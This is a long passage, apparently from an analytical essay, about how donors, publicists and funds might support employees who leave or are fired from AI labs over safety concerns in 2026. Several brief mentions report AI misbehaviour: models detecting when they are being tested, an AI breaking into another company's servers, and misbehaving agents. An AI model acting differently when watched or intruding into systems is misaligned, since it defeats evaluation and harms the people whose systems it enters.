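The two accounts agree on more than the public quarrel suggests. The researchers acknowledge that Korbak and Balesni were in frequent contact with outsiders, that Balesni shared documents and that Wang opened an executive's email, but they dispute that any of this broke the rules. OpenAI said the mishandling went *beyond* work with an evaluator, which seems to imply that this work was part of the problem. That fits what Korbak says he heard. The company has not said publicly which information reached whom. It may have legal or security reasons for withholding those details, but outsiders can't check the charge without them. The disappearing messages don't settle the matter either. Many people use the setting for ordinary privacy, and it also destroys the record that could have cleared the researchers.

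OpenAI's denial could be accurate even if the researchers' complaint is fair. A company can tolerate criticism and still fire people for sharing information with outsiders, and employees who had treated such sharing as part of their job would be right to feel that the rules had changed. The dismissals would then be a poor example of punishment for dissent itself. The three did much of their work through channels they understood OpenAI to support, and they published their letter criticising the company only after it fired them.

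Colleagues still at OpenAI don't know which account is right. The letter says that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Wang drew a harsher lesson: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". A cautious employee who can't tell whether the offence was leaking, using a messaging app or expressing an opinion will probably avoid all three. The dismissals could therefore make dissent seem riskier even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

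### What happened to the three afterwards

Public backing came quickly. By 5 October the US congressman Greg Casar had called the firings outrageous, written that they looked like the firing of whistleblowers and promised to demand transparency from OpenAI. National news organisations covered the researchers' side as soon as the researchers gave it. But Bullock said he would withhold judgment until he knew what the employees had shared and with whom, and METR declined to comment to NPR. An evaluator that relies on AI companies for access may have reason to stay out of such a dispute, which would leave dismissed employees without the witness who knows most about their work.

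The researchers got some of what they asked for. Their letter urged OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, to let its safety staff talk openly with outside experts, and to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, as Sam Altman had promised on 12 September. The staff memo said the company "strongly" agreed. The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The agreements let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

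By early December 2026 it was unclear whether any of the three had found a new job, hired a lawyer or received money from donors, and nobody had estimated the value of the equity they lost. The loss could be large. Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025, and the other two joined after work had begun on a paper that the three published in July of that year, so all of them had probably been there for less than two years. If their shares vested evenly over four years, each forfeited more than half of the original grant. OpenAI's 2024 promise not to cancel vested units should protect the rest, if the company applies it to people it accuses of misconduct.

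All three can probably find work, since Korbak used to work at Anthropic, Balesni was a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, and Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. But an accusation of mishandling secrets is a serious handicap in this field. A rival lab would have to trust them with its own secrets, and a nonprofit that evaluates OpenAI's models might hesitate to put forward someone whom OpenAI had escorted out of the building.

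Optimists can reply that press coverage limited the damage. A prospective employer who looks up Korbak will find his side of the story beside the company's, whereas someone dismissed without publicity would have only a gap in their résumé to explain. OpenAI also had to state publicly that it does not fire people for raising concerns, and the next employee it dismisses can quote that statement.

Even so, publicity achieved less than it had in 2024, when a week of coverage led OpenAI to abandon its exit agreements. OpenAI could drop those terms easily because few people were willing to defend them. It would have had to withdraw an accusation against three named people to reverse the dismissals, and it stood by its decision. The coverage also spread that accusation widely before the researchers had answered it. In their letter, they say they did not give the story to the media and "would much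 rather not have been unexpectedly thrown into the spotlight".

The prospect of bad publicity did not prevent the firings either. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed that it had warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents, California's attorney general issued the company an investigative subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic became public. If OpenAI expected criticism, it had an unusually strong reason to keep three well-connected safety researchers. It may have considered their conduct too serious to overlook, and it may also have judged, correctly so far, that it could withstand the criticism.

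### A safety executive and the erotica dispute

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT. The company said it had fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

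The order of events does not show that she lost her job because she objected. Executives often oppose product plans, and some also commit misconduct. To find out why she lost her job, an outsider would need the complaint, the investigation file and records of how the company treated similar complaints against people who had supported the plan. OpenAI has most of those records. By contrast, journalists could check OpenAI's statements about its exit agreements in 2024 because former employees had kept the documents containing the threat.

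Her case shows why it is hard to support dissenters. A donor who offers to compensate people dismissed for criticism has to decide who qualifies, and an employer can always give another reason for the dismissal. If the donor pays whenever a dismissed employee blames retaliation, some of the money will go to people who deserved to lose their jobs, but if the donor waits for proof, the money may arrive years late. An accusation of discrimination is also likely to deter supporters who would have defended her over a policy disagreement.

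KFGO notes that in the same week, an OpenAI engineer wrote on X, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing". The article mentions no consequences for the engineer. Expressing general alarm probably carries less risk than opposing a particular launch, because it does not interfere with anything the company has decided to do.

### Has the risk grown since 2024?

These dismissals show that speaking up or working closely with outsiders can end in dismissal, but not that the risk is greater than it was two years earlier, when employees described OpenAI in much the same terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, says HR gave him an official warning for sending his security memo to the board and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. Before his dismissal, interviewers questioned him about his team's loyalty to the company.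 thezvi concluded from his account that OpenAI seemed to treat any raising of concerns as a threat. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of human-level AI, and said the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what researchers could publish.

Korbak and colleagues, by contrast, write that staff at OpenAI could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the week the three were dismissed. OpenAI may have become more tolerant between 2024 and 2026 and then changed course, or the three, who worked closely with senior people, may have had more freedom than most. Either way, their letter is evidence of a sudden change in the autumn of 2026 rather than a steady decline since 2024.

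Counting dismissals won't settle the question, because the number of people who speak out has also changed. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a 2026 petition on pacing AI development. A company that fired people simply for holding such views would have dismissed far more than three. A proper comparison would divide the number of dissenters dismissed each year by the number who dissented, and also account for what each dismissed person lost. The invented figures below show how the results can conflict.

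| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who dissented | 40 | 200 |
| Dissenters dismissed | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of dismissal | 5% | 2% |
| Average unvested equity lost | $1 million | $5 million |
| Expected loss of equity | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In this example, the number of dismissals doubles and the chance of dismissal falls by more than half, but the expected loss still doubles because the shares are worth so much more. The steep rise in Anthropic's valuation is therefore the pessimists' best evidence that dissent has become costlier, since it could outweigh even a large fall in the chance of dismissal.

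The comparison would also need a control group. AI companies dismiss people for ordinary reasons too, so a 2% dismissal rate among critics would be little evidence of retaliation if colleagues in similar jobs who never criticised anything were dismissed at the same rate. An annual anonymous survey could also ask employees whether they think their employer would punish them for raising a safety concern. The companies could produce most of these figures from their own records, but outsiders see only the cases that reach the press. "We were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances", Wang wrote. If she is right, the known cases understate the risk, but some of the missing cases may date from 2024 or earlier, and including them could make the increase since then look smaller.

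## The view that support brings a cost of its own

Some observers think support can leave a dissenter worse off, whereas optimists and pessimists both consider it a gain and disagree about how large. A critic who learns that a publicist arranged her interviews, or that a foundation pays her salary, can call her a paid advocate without addressing what she said about AI.

A dissenter who takes a grant from an effective altruist funder can also expect hostility from the movement's critics, who come from opposing sides. By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism, which funds much of the work on AI risk, for promoting AI "doom", as Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement's ties to AI companies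 are too strong for it to stop them, and that it is too willing to let AI take control of the future.

Support may also influence what a dissenter later says. Suppose a former engineer lives on a grant from a funder who worries about human extinction. If she comes to think mass unemployment is the more urgent danger, she has a financial reason to keep talking about extinction. The funder doesn't need to instruct her, because she can see which projects it has paid for.

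A loss of credibility matters most to someone who left in order to change minds. Her success depends on two numbers:

*People persuaded = people reached × share of them who believe her*

Suppose she would reach 10 million people alone and persuade 4% of them, or 400,000. A publicist triples her audience to 30 million, but news of the publicist's role halves the share to 2%. She still persuades 600,000, so the help is worth having. It would backfire only if the share fell below about 1.3%. A publicist can add little for someone who already has an enormous audience, so even a small loss of trust may outweigh the gain. Jacob Coxon was in roughly that position in September 2026.

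### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, worked on pretraining, the stage when a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. He added that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

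The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the same report. Mills put the main post at over 115 million views the next day, and by 25 September it had 173 million. One person can view a post several times, so presumably fewer people read it. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon within a day and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

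Coxon told Mills that Anthropic's staff had to stay six months before any stock vested, so he left two months too early to keep any. He presented this as a reason to believe him: "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The value of the forfeited grant is unclear. He also still owned equity in OpenAI from his previous job.

Coxon's OpenAI shares complicate his claim to independence. He wants governments to slow AI development, which would probably reduce the value of the shares, so holding them gave him a reason to keep quiet. Some sceptics, however, suspect that talk of AI's dangers helps the companies by making their products seem all-powerful. If so, his warning could have raised the value of his shares. Coxon denied that it was a "marketing stunt". The sceptics' theory also fits badly with his proposals, which would restrict the training of new models at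 every leading lab, including OpenAI.

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of a specific wrong. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do later. He also described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which he thought could help people justify pushing ahead. He said, as a routine fact of the work, that models now often detect when researchers are testing them. Most of what he said was a forecast by someone who had seen the technology firsthand, although news outlets called him a whistleblower. Readers who can't check a forecast have to decide how far to trust the forecaster, and this made Coxon vulnerable to questions about who was helping him.

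Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked Coxon to testify at a 5 October hearing on a package of AI bills, and he confirmed that he would, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The organisers also expected Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were due to send representatives, three of them after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. Coxon, a junior researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, would thus have the same platform as the head of the team that tests the company's models for dangerous capabilities.

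On 9 November Coxon spoke to about 200 people at Stanford in a conversation with the political scientist Rob Reich. He proposed limiting training to 5% of the computing power used for AI, with an international agency to monitor the chips, according to Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*. He accused the leading labs of insincerely endorsing a slowdown to keep their employees from leaving en masse. He said that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the White House adviser David Sacks "only say things that benefit their stock price". A listener who applied the same test to Coxon would have to ask whether his OpenAI shares influence what he says.

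After two months of attention, Coxon was still not convinced that resigning had achieved much. "I very much feel like I'm still shouting into the wind", he said. He called political activism "kind of cringe" but necessary, and thought pressure on governments would do more than protests at individual companies. When Reich asked what careers he would recommend, Coxon said that technically minded students had about a year to contribute at labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over improving itself. He evidently does not think everyone worried about AI should stay out of the companies he left.

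### Who arranged the interviews

By late September, much of the argument about Coxon was about who was helping him. He had said he was not working with any outside organisation. On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent advocates of AI safety, had been booking his interviews. The forum user SmokingJoe (2026) reproduced the publication's announcement in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. Pirate Wires relied on unnamed sources, one of whom it described as having direct knowledge. That source said DEY. had also booked Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement.

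The allegation about Soares is the more serious one. A person whose post has just reached 100 million people will receive more interview requests than he can read, and a publicist who sorts through them isn't inventing his opinions. Anthropic and OpenAI have communications departments that do this for their executives. But if DEY. arranged Soares's interviews because it knew that Coxon was about to resign, people outside Anthropic had planned part of the publicity before the public knew about the resignation. Only one anonymous source supports that claim, and Soares often speaks to journalists about AI, so the overlap could have been a coincidence.

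It is also unclear whether Coxon's denial was false. He may have made it before DEY. offered to help, or he may have taken "working with" an organisation to mean being on its payroll. The announcement does not date the denial or the start of the firm's work, and does not identify who, if anyone, paid the firm. If a nonprofit paid, the bookings were donor support in kind. If DEY. worked for free, it may have hoped that Coxon's fame would help its other clients. It is unclear whether Coxon has responded to the report.

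Two weeks earlier, Lambert (2026) had explained Coxon's fame differently in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. He wrote that Coxon had "stumbled into" the moment, unaware of what was coming. Researchers had resigned over safety for years without much effect outside their own circles. Lambert argued that 2026 was different because the public had just watched AI produce a major mathematical result and break into another company's servers, and was ready to be frightened. He wrote this before the report about DEY., but the two accounts are compatible, since a firm can arrange interviews far more easily than it can make a post spread to 100 million people overnight. The Associated Press also got no reply when it first asked Coxon for comment, which is slight evidence that nobody was managing his press at the very start.

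The report still gave his critics a simple story. The next morning the conservative site RedState published Smith (2026), *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*. The headline put "whistleblower" in quotation marks and focused on the help he had received. A reader could conclude that Coxon had been caught out and learn nothing about whether AI companies were moving too fast.

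### Ben Goertzel's criticism

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected to Coxon's backers on different grounds, before anyone had mentioned DEY. He has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, so he has his own reasons to resist calls for a halt. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he argued that the press had reversed the order of events. Reporters described a programmer who became alarmed by his work, but according to Goertzel, Coxon had been alarmed for years before he took it on.

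Goertzel's evidence concerns 2021 and 2022, before Coxon worked on advanced language models. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change how politics is done. The college had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he won a scholarship of $20,159 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to a research group's reading of the foundation's filings. Goertzel concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip", because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. He adds that 80,000 Hours, the careers nonprofit, has for years encouraged young people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. He infers that Coxon followed this advice and then timed his resignation for maximum effect.

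The evidence supports some of this. If Coxon already feared advanced AI in 2022, outsiders can learn less from his resignation about what he saw at the labs than if he had arrived unworried. He also told TIME that he admired Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project and hoped to do similar work, so he may well need money from similar donors in future.

The rest is conjecture. A scholarship of about $20,000 in 2022 was not payment for a resignation four years later, and it was probably far smaller than the stock Coxon gave up. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, as Goertzel points out, so Coxon was attacking a company in which his benefactor had invested. This suggests that the scholarship had not secured his loyalty. If he had planned to resign for effect, he could have waited two more months, kept some of his stock and published the same post. Leaving early made the story better, but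 itLost him that stock. Even Goertzel thinks that Coxon's fears seem "heartfelt".

Coxon has also said things that an obedient spokesman would have left out. At Stanford, according to Grayson, he said that people at Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and people who wrote *AI 2027* had privately discussed whether a coup by Anthropic against the US government would benefit the world. This is only his account, and people can discuss such an idea without favouring it, but the claim was embarrassing for the group whose work he hoped to imitate. Kokotajlo's case also suggests that donors tolerate some independence. His project has kept its main backers even though he now expects human-level AI later than in the original scenario. Neither example rules out quieter pressure that leads a grantee not to write something.

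### Who spread the attacks

Coxon's defenders replied that his critics had backers too. Johnston (2026) makes this argument most fully in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the newsletter Model Republic. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that had criticised people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the evaluator METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

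Each line of attack existed long before Coxon resigned, but rose sharply just afterward. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts connected with the White House, the AI industry and political groups that oppose regulation. He named the advocacy groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Around the same time, President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

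Johnston founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies, so he is not a neutral observer of his own side's opponents. He acknowledges, however, that safety groups are numerous and well funded and that they deserve scepticism. He also lists several loud critics with no known ties to the industry, including some on the left who dismiss fears about AI as hype.

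Johnston's method can show who took part in the backlash but not that anyone organised it. He looked for accounts promoting the attacks, so his figures don't measure how common such attacks were among everyone discussing Coxon. A matching search for accounts that praised Coxon might have found an equally dense network of nonprofits, donors and their staff. The sudden rise in September is also weak evidence of coordination, because people with similar jobs and opinions tend to react to the same news at the same time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of slowing down in the same period, and Johnston thinks the essay probably explains why METR became a target.

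The analysis weakens one use of the argument about money. If an investor in AI companies tells the public to ignore Coxon because of his backers, the public has the same reason to ignore the investor. If listeners discount both, they have to look at the evidence about AI, which the accusation had let them avoid.

### Funding and the truth of a warning

People who hear a warning about an AI system usually can't inspect the system, so they have to judge the danger from the fact that somebody gave the warning. Support can make that fact less informative, depending on whom it encourages to speak.

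Suppose that a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab is hiding a serious danger. She believes there is a 30% chance that an employee would speak out if the danger were real, and a 5% chance if it were not. If an employee speaks out, she should raise her estimate to 60%. Now suppose that anyone who speaks out can expect a grant and a magazine profile, and that this raises the two probabilities to 40% and 20%. The same warning should then raise her estimate to only 33%, because false warnings would be much more common.

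Support makes warnings less informative only when it increases false ones by a larger factor than true ones. If it doubled both of the original probabilities, to 60% and 10%, the listener would still be 60% confident that a warning was true, and she would hear twice as many true warnings. Support could easily increase false warnings more if donors pay for alarming opinions, but this is much less likely if they pay for legal advice or for evidence that others can check.

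One of the New York bills, proposed by Menin, would give whistleblowers a share of the fines or penalties that authorities recover from AI companies after a reported violation, according to The Straits Times. A false report would usually earn nothing. A critic could still say that a whistleblower spoke for money, perhaps with more reason than in Coxon's case, but the authorities would have examined the whistleblower's accusation before she was paid. The scheme would do little for someone like Coxon, who reported no violation.

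A source's motive also matters less when documents or independent confirmation support the claim. OpenAI's exit agreements were real whether or not the people who leaked them had friends among donors. Coxon offered no documents in his post, but readers could check part of what he said against other sources. Two Anthropic employees agreed with him in public while still working there, and the company's own listing documents warned that AI may pose "existential risks to humanity", as a Straits Times headline put it. This evidence supports his claim that people in the industry take the danger seriously, but it can't show that extinction is likely.

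### Whether disclosure would help

If Coxon did have help, he could have said so in his first interview, naming the firm and whoever was paying it. Pirate Wires would then have had very little to report, and RedState would not have had the contrast between his denial and the later story that its headline depended on. Journalists could also have asked him about the arrangement in interviews, instead of anonymous sources being left to describe it.

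Disclosure would not have satisfied Goertzel, who was complaining about Coxon's beliefs and friends. Coxon could have mentioned the fellowship and the scholarship too, but opening a resignation post with a list of old grants might have made readers suspicious of money they would otherwise have considered trivial. For a little-known dissenter, disclosure might even prompt an attack by giving critics information they would not have bothered to look for.

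An experiment could measure these effects. Researchers would show several groups the same warning from a former employee. One group would learn nothing about her backing, another would hear about it from her, and another would read about it in a journalist's exposé after she had denied it. The researchers would then ask each group how honest she seemed and, separately, how dangerous they thought the technology was. If the exposé damaged her credibility much more than her own disclosure did, the harm would come mainly from concealment, and dissenters could avoid most of it by disclosing their support. If both damaged it equally, people would be objecting to the support itself. A further group could read a reassuring statement from a company employee along with the value of his shares, to test whether readers also discount claims from people with a financial interest in the company.

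### Dissenters without backers

Critics may be just as hard on a dissenter without support, since they can still claim she is bitter, incompetent or looking for fame. None of OpenAI's accusations against Tomek Korbak, his two colleagues and the safety executive it had fired earlier, fair or not, depended on who was funding the employees.

Attention probably predicts attacks better than money does. Coxon's critics began researching his past after his post had reached a vast audience, and few people would have looked into a 2022 scholarship held by a researcher with 300 followers. Attention also attracts publicists and donors, so well-supported dissenters would tend to receive more abuse even if the support did nothing to provoke it. A fair comparison would match dissenters who had backing with dissenters who didn't but reached audiences of similar size. Coxon's audience was so large that a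 match for him would be hard to find.

Backing did change the content of the attacks by giving critics a named firm, an apparent contradiction and a connection to a movement that the White House was already denouncing. But DEY. probably added little to the reach of a post that had spread so far in one night. If Pirate Wires was right about the bookings, Coxon accepted help that he needed less than almost any dissenter before him, and his denial made that help more damaging. An unknown employee with a documented complaint would benefit more from a publicist and, if she were open about the arrangement, would probably risk less.

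## Whether donors can replace what employees give up

Donors can help most directly by giving employees money to replace lost shares. In 2024, a handful of wealthy people could have covered the roughly $2 million that Daniel Kokotajlo risked. AI companies' valuations have since multiplied, and their employees' stakes have grown with them.

### How far the stakes have grown

| Date | Company | Valuation | Occasion |
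|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $157 billion | Funding round |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | $58 billion | First share buyback |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $500 billion | Staff sold $6.6 billion of shares |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | $350 billion | Funding round, then a staff share sale |
| By June 2026 | Anthropic | $900 billion | Funding round |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion | OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from staff |
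| November 2026 | Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | Stock market listing |

Anthropic's private valuations come from Wilson, and its value at listing comes from Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*. OpenAI's 2024 figure is the widely reported valuation from that October's funding round, and the later two come from 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site. Anthropic stock worth $1 million when granted in May 2025 would have been worth about $26 million at the listing price, less some dilution from newly issued shares.

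Anthropic's filings show that its employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. At the listing price of $83, the average option was worth about $80. The options were therefore worth roughly $144 billion and the other awards $91 billion, which together is close to the $232 billion total that several outlets reported.

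Cameron also cites Hill.com estimates that up to 2,800 of the 5,300 employees held more than $10 million and 600 held more than $100 million. If those estimates are right, the median employee held around $10 million, about a quarter of the $44 million mean. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, gives a lower count for the top group, at least 400. The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* puts even people hired in the past two years at $10 million to $35 million, but it does not explain the estimate. That would put nearly everyone at the company above $10 million, which contradicts Hill.com's figures. None of these estimates separates vested from unvested shares, so they overstate what most people would lose by resigning.

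Ordinary annual pay also includes a great deal of stock. OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). That was about six times what Google paid before it went public, after adjusting for inflation. As of May 2026, an engineer at OpenAI's fifth level earned about $1.15 million a year, $774,000 of it in stock, while a senior software engineer at Anthropic earned $316,000 in salary and $247,000 in stock, according to Levels.fyi data published by the recruitment company Pin. The Anthropic stock figure presumably uses the shares' value when they were granted, so it leaves out the growth that produced the fortunes above.

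There is no equally good figure for Google DeepMind. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* repeats a New York Times estimate that DeepMind spent about $345,000 per employee in 2014, but that is too old to be much use. DeepMind's staff now receive stock in Google, a listed company worth more than $4 trillion. 凤凰网科技's *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才？* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, attributes the departure of several leading Google researchers partly to that stock's limited upside. Google would have to be worth $40 trillion for a DeepMind researcher's $2 million grant to grow tenfold. What she would lose by resigning is therefore much easier to predict and insure than what someone at a younger company would lose.

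### Two employees with the same stake

The following figures are illustrations. Suppose a well-known safety researcher and an engineer nobody has heard of would each lose $2 million in unvested shares by resigning in protest. Donors who decide to help would pay $1.5 million. The researcher has a 70% chance of receiving it and the engineer a 5% chance. Leaving other losses aside, the formula for expected net cost gives:

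*Researcher: $2 million − ($1.5 million × 70%) = $950,000*

*Engineer: $2 million − ($1.5 million × 5%) = $1,925,000*

Now the share price rises tenfold, so that each of them would lose $20 million.

| Illustration | Known researcher | Unknown engineer |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million stake, $1.5 million in support | $950,000 | $1,925,000 |
| $20 million stake, $1.5 million in support | $18.95 million | $19.925 million |
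| $20 million stake, $15 million in support | $9.5 million | $19.25 million |

At the lower price, the prospect of support covers a little over half of the researcher's loss. After the rise, it covers about 5%. Because she is well known, that prospect is still worth $975,000 more to her than to the obscure engineer, but the difference hardly matters when each would give up almost $20 million.

Donors could restore the researcher's position by paying ten times as much, but a single payment of $15 million would equal 44% of the total the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025. It would also widen the gap between the two employees' expected payments to $9.75 million, because the engineer would still have only a 5% chance of being chosen. Raising that chance would help her far more than raising the amount.

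The formula treats every dollar as equally valuable, but people don't. Losing $20 million that you have never been able to spend may hurt less than losing the $200,000 a year that pays for your house. The yearly income is also much cheaper for donors to replace. Three years of it comes to $600,000 per person, so the fund's 2025 budget could have supported 57 people, or replaced fewer than two $20 million stakes.

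### Employees who no longer need donors

Rising share prices have also made some employees rich enough to leave without donors' help. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. OpenAI had tripled the limit from $10 million at investors' request. The remaining sellers averaged about $8 million. Someone with $5 million left after tax could draw $200,000 a year from it at 4%, the same living allowance as in the example above, without having to apply to a funder or keep one satisfied.

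Anthropic's listing is beginning to do the same for its staff. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. If the price held steady, an employee with $10 million in stock could sell $1 million at once and $3.5 million later.

This freedom is mostly limited to people who have been at a company for years. OpenAI kept its two-year holding rule for the 2025 sale, so a recent hire could have a very large unvested grant and no proceeds from earlier sales. Jacob Coxon, who forfeited all his Anthropic stock, was unusual in having equity from a previous AI job.

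Having money also doesn't necessarily make someone willing to leave. When Anthropic's staff could sell shares in early 2026, they sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors reportedly wanted to buy. One possible reason, according to 金融界, is that they expected a higher price after the listing. People who keep their shares for that reason have a growing financial interest in the company's reputation, even if the shares have vested and they could resign without losing any.

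### How a replacement fund could work

A donor can pay a dissenter afterwards or promise in advance to pay anyone who meets certain conditions. Paying afterwards is simpler because the donor can see what the person did and what they gave up, but the next employee can't count on being paid too. Employees can rely on a promise made in advance if it is a binding contract with enough money behind it. A fund would need $1 billion to cover 50 people with stakes of $20 million each.

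Tax complicates the choice between a gift and a promised payment. In the United States, the recipient of a true gift owes no income tax on it, though the giver may owe gift tax. A payment promised in return for speaking out would probably count as income. At a tax rate of 40%, a promised $2 million would leave the employee with $1.2 million, the same as a $1.2 million gift. She would have owed tax on her shares too, so a fund that wanted to replace them exactly would need to match what she would have kept after tax.

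Vested shares are the easier loss to cover. Companies rarely threaten to take them back, the number of shares is known, and the company may withdraw the threat. If donors had paid Kokotajlo in April 2024, they would have compensated him for a loss that OpenAI ruled out in May. A fund could avoid this by lending the money and asking for repayment if the employee recovers the shares.

A court may sometimes be able to make the company pay. Whistleblower laws do not explicitly protect equity, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), but in some cases there is precedent for orders that compensate employees for losing it. If $300,000 in legal fees bought a 20% chance of recovering $20 million, the expected recovery would be $4 million, more than thirteen times the fees. The money would come from the employer, which can afford it. This route is open to an employee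 whose employer illegally punished her, but not to a researcher who resigned voluntarily.

Unvested shares raise a harder question of fairness, because the employee has not yet done the work to earn them. Suppose she received $1 million of Anthropic stock in May 2025, vesting evenly over four years, and resigned when the company listed 18 months later. Five-eighths of the stock would be unvested, worth about $16 million before dilution. A new employer might replace the original $625,000 with its own grant, but no ordinary job offer would match the other $15.6 million, which is growth in Anthropic's share price. A donor could reasonably prefer to spend that money on research or on legal help for dozens of people.

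The fund also has to value the shares. This is easier for Anthropic now that its stock trades publicly, but the price is unstable. According to Canelakes, it opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, a fall that would have reduced a $2 million stake to $1.57 million. For OpenAI, a fund would have to use the price from the latest funding round or staff sale, which a former employee might be unable to get.

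A fund could match an employee's loss closely by paying in instalments on the dates when the shares would have vested, at the share price on each date. But if the price kept rising, there would be no limit to what the fund might owe. The obvious protection is for the fund to hold shares in the same company, so that its assets rise with what it owes.

Checking a claim can be as difficult as deciding how much to pay for it. An employee who shows a fund confidential documents to prove her warning was justified may break her contract, and the company might sue the fund for encouraging her. Lawyers bound by professional secrecy could review the evidence instead. A fund could also pay only for legally protected disclosures, such as reports to regulators, but that would exclude people such as Coxon, whose warning disclosed no wrongdoing.

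Any generous promise would also attract people who were leaving anyway. An engineer with $2 million in unvested shares who has decided to start a company will lose them whether or not she criticises her employer. If a fund replaces 70% of such losses for dissenters, she can earn $1.4 million by publishing a warning as she leaves. The fund could discourage this by asking for evidence that others can check, and by refusing people who accept equity from another AI company soon after leaving. It should not pay more for more frightening claims or a larger audience. Leaving part of the loss uncovered would also help, but it deters only people who would otherwise have stayed.

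No standing fund appears to exist that promises to replace the equity AI employees give up. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* (2026) lists a guide to three vetted organisations that instead give AI whistleblowers free legal advice and grants. Replacing lost shares would take far more money than paying for lawyers, and the donors who have supported dissenters so far have not had that much to spend.

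### The established donors and the new ones

Coefficient Giving, which backed Miles Brundage's institute, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which backs Kokotajlo's project, both make large grants by nonprofit standards. Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, was $36 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That is slightly more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all its grantees combined in 2025, but less than the average Anthropic employee's equity is worth.

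Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told the news site Semafor that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan notes that this figure is a projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. So far, only Anthropic has done so.

Anthropic and its staff have already committed stock on a scale that dwarfs the older funders. Canelakes describes three sources:

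- The company has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into its Public Benefit Fund, and may add more if the share price rises enough.
- About half of its employees take part in a donation programme, with an estimated $23 billion of stock pledged. Anthropic matches each pledged share with three of its own for longer-serving staff and with one for newer staff.
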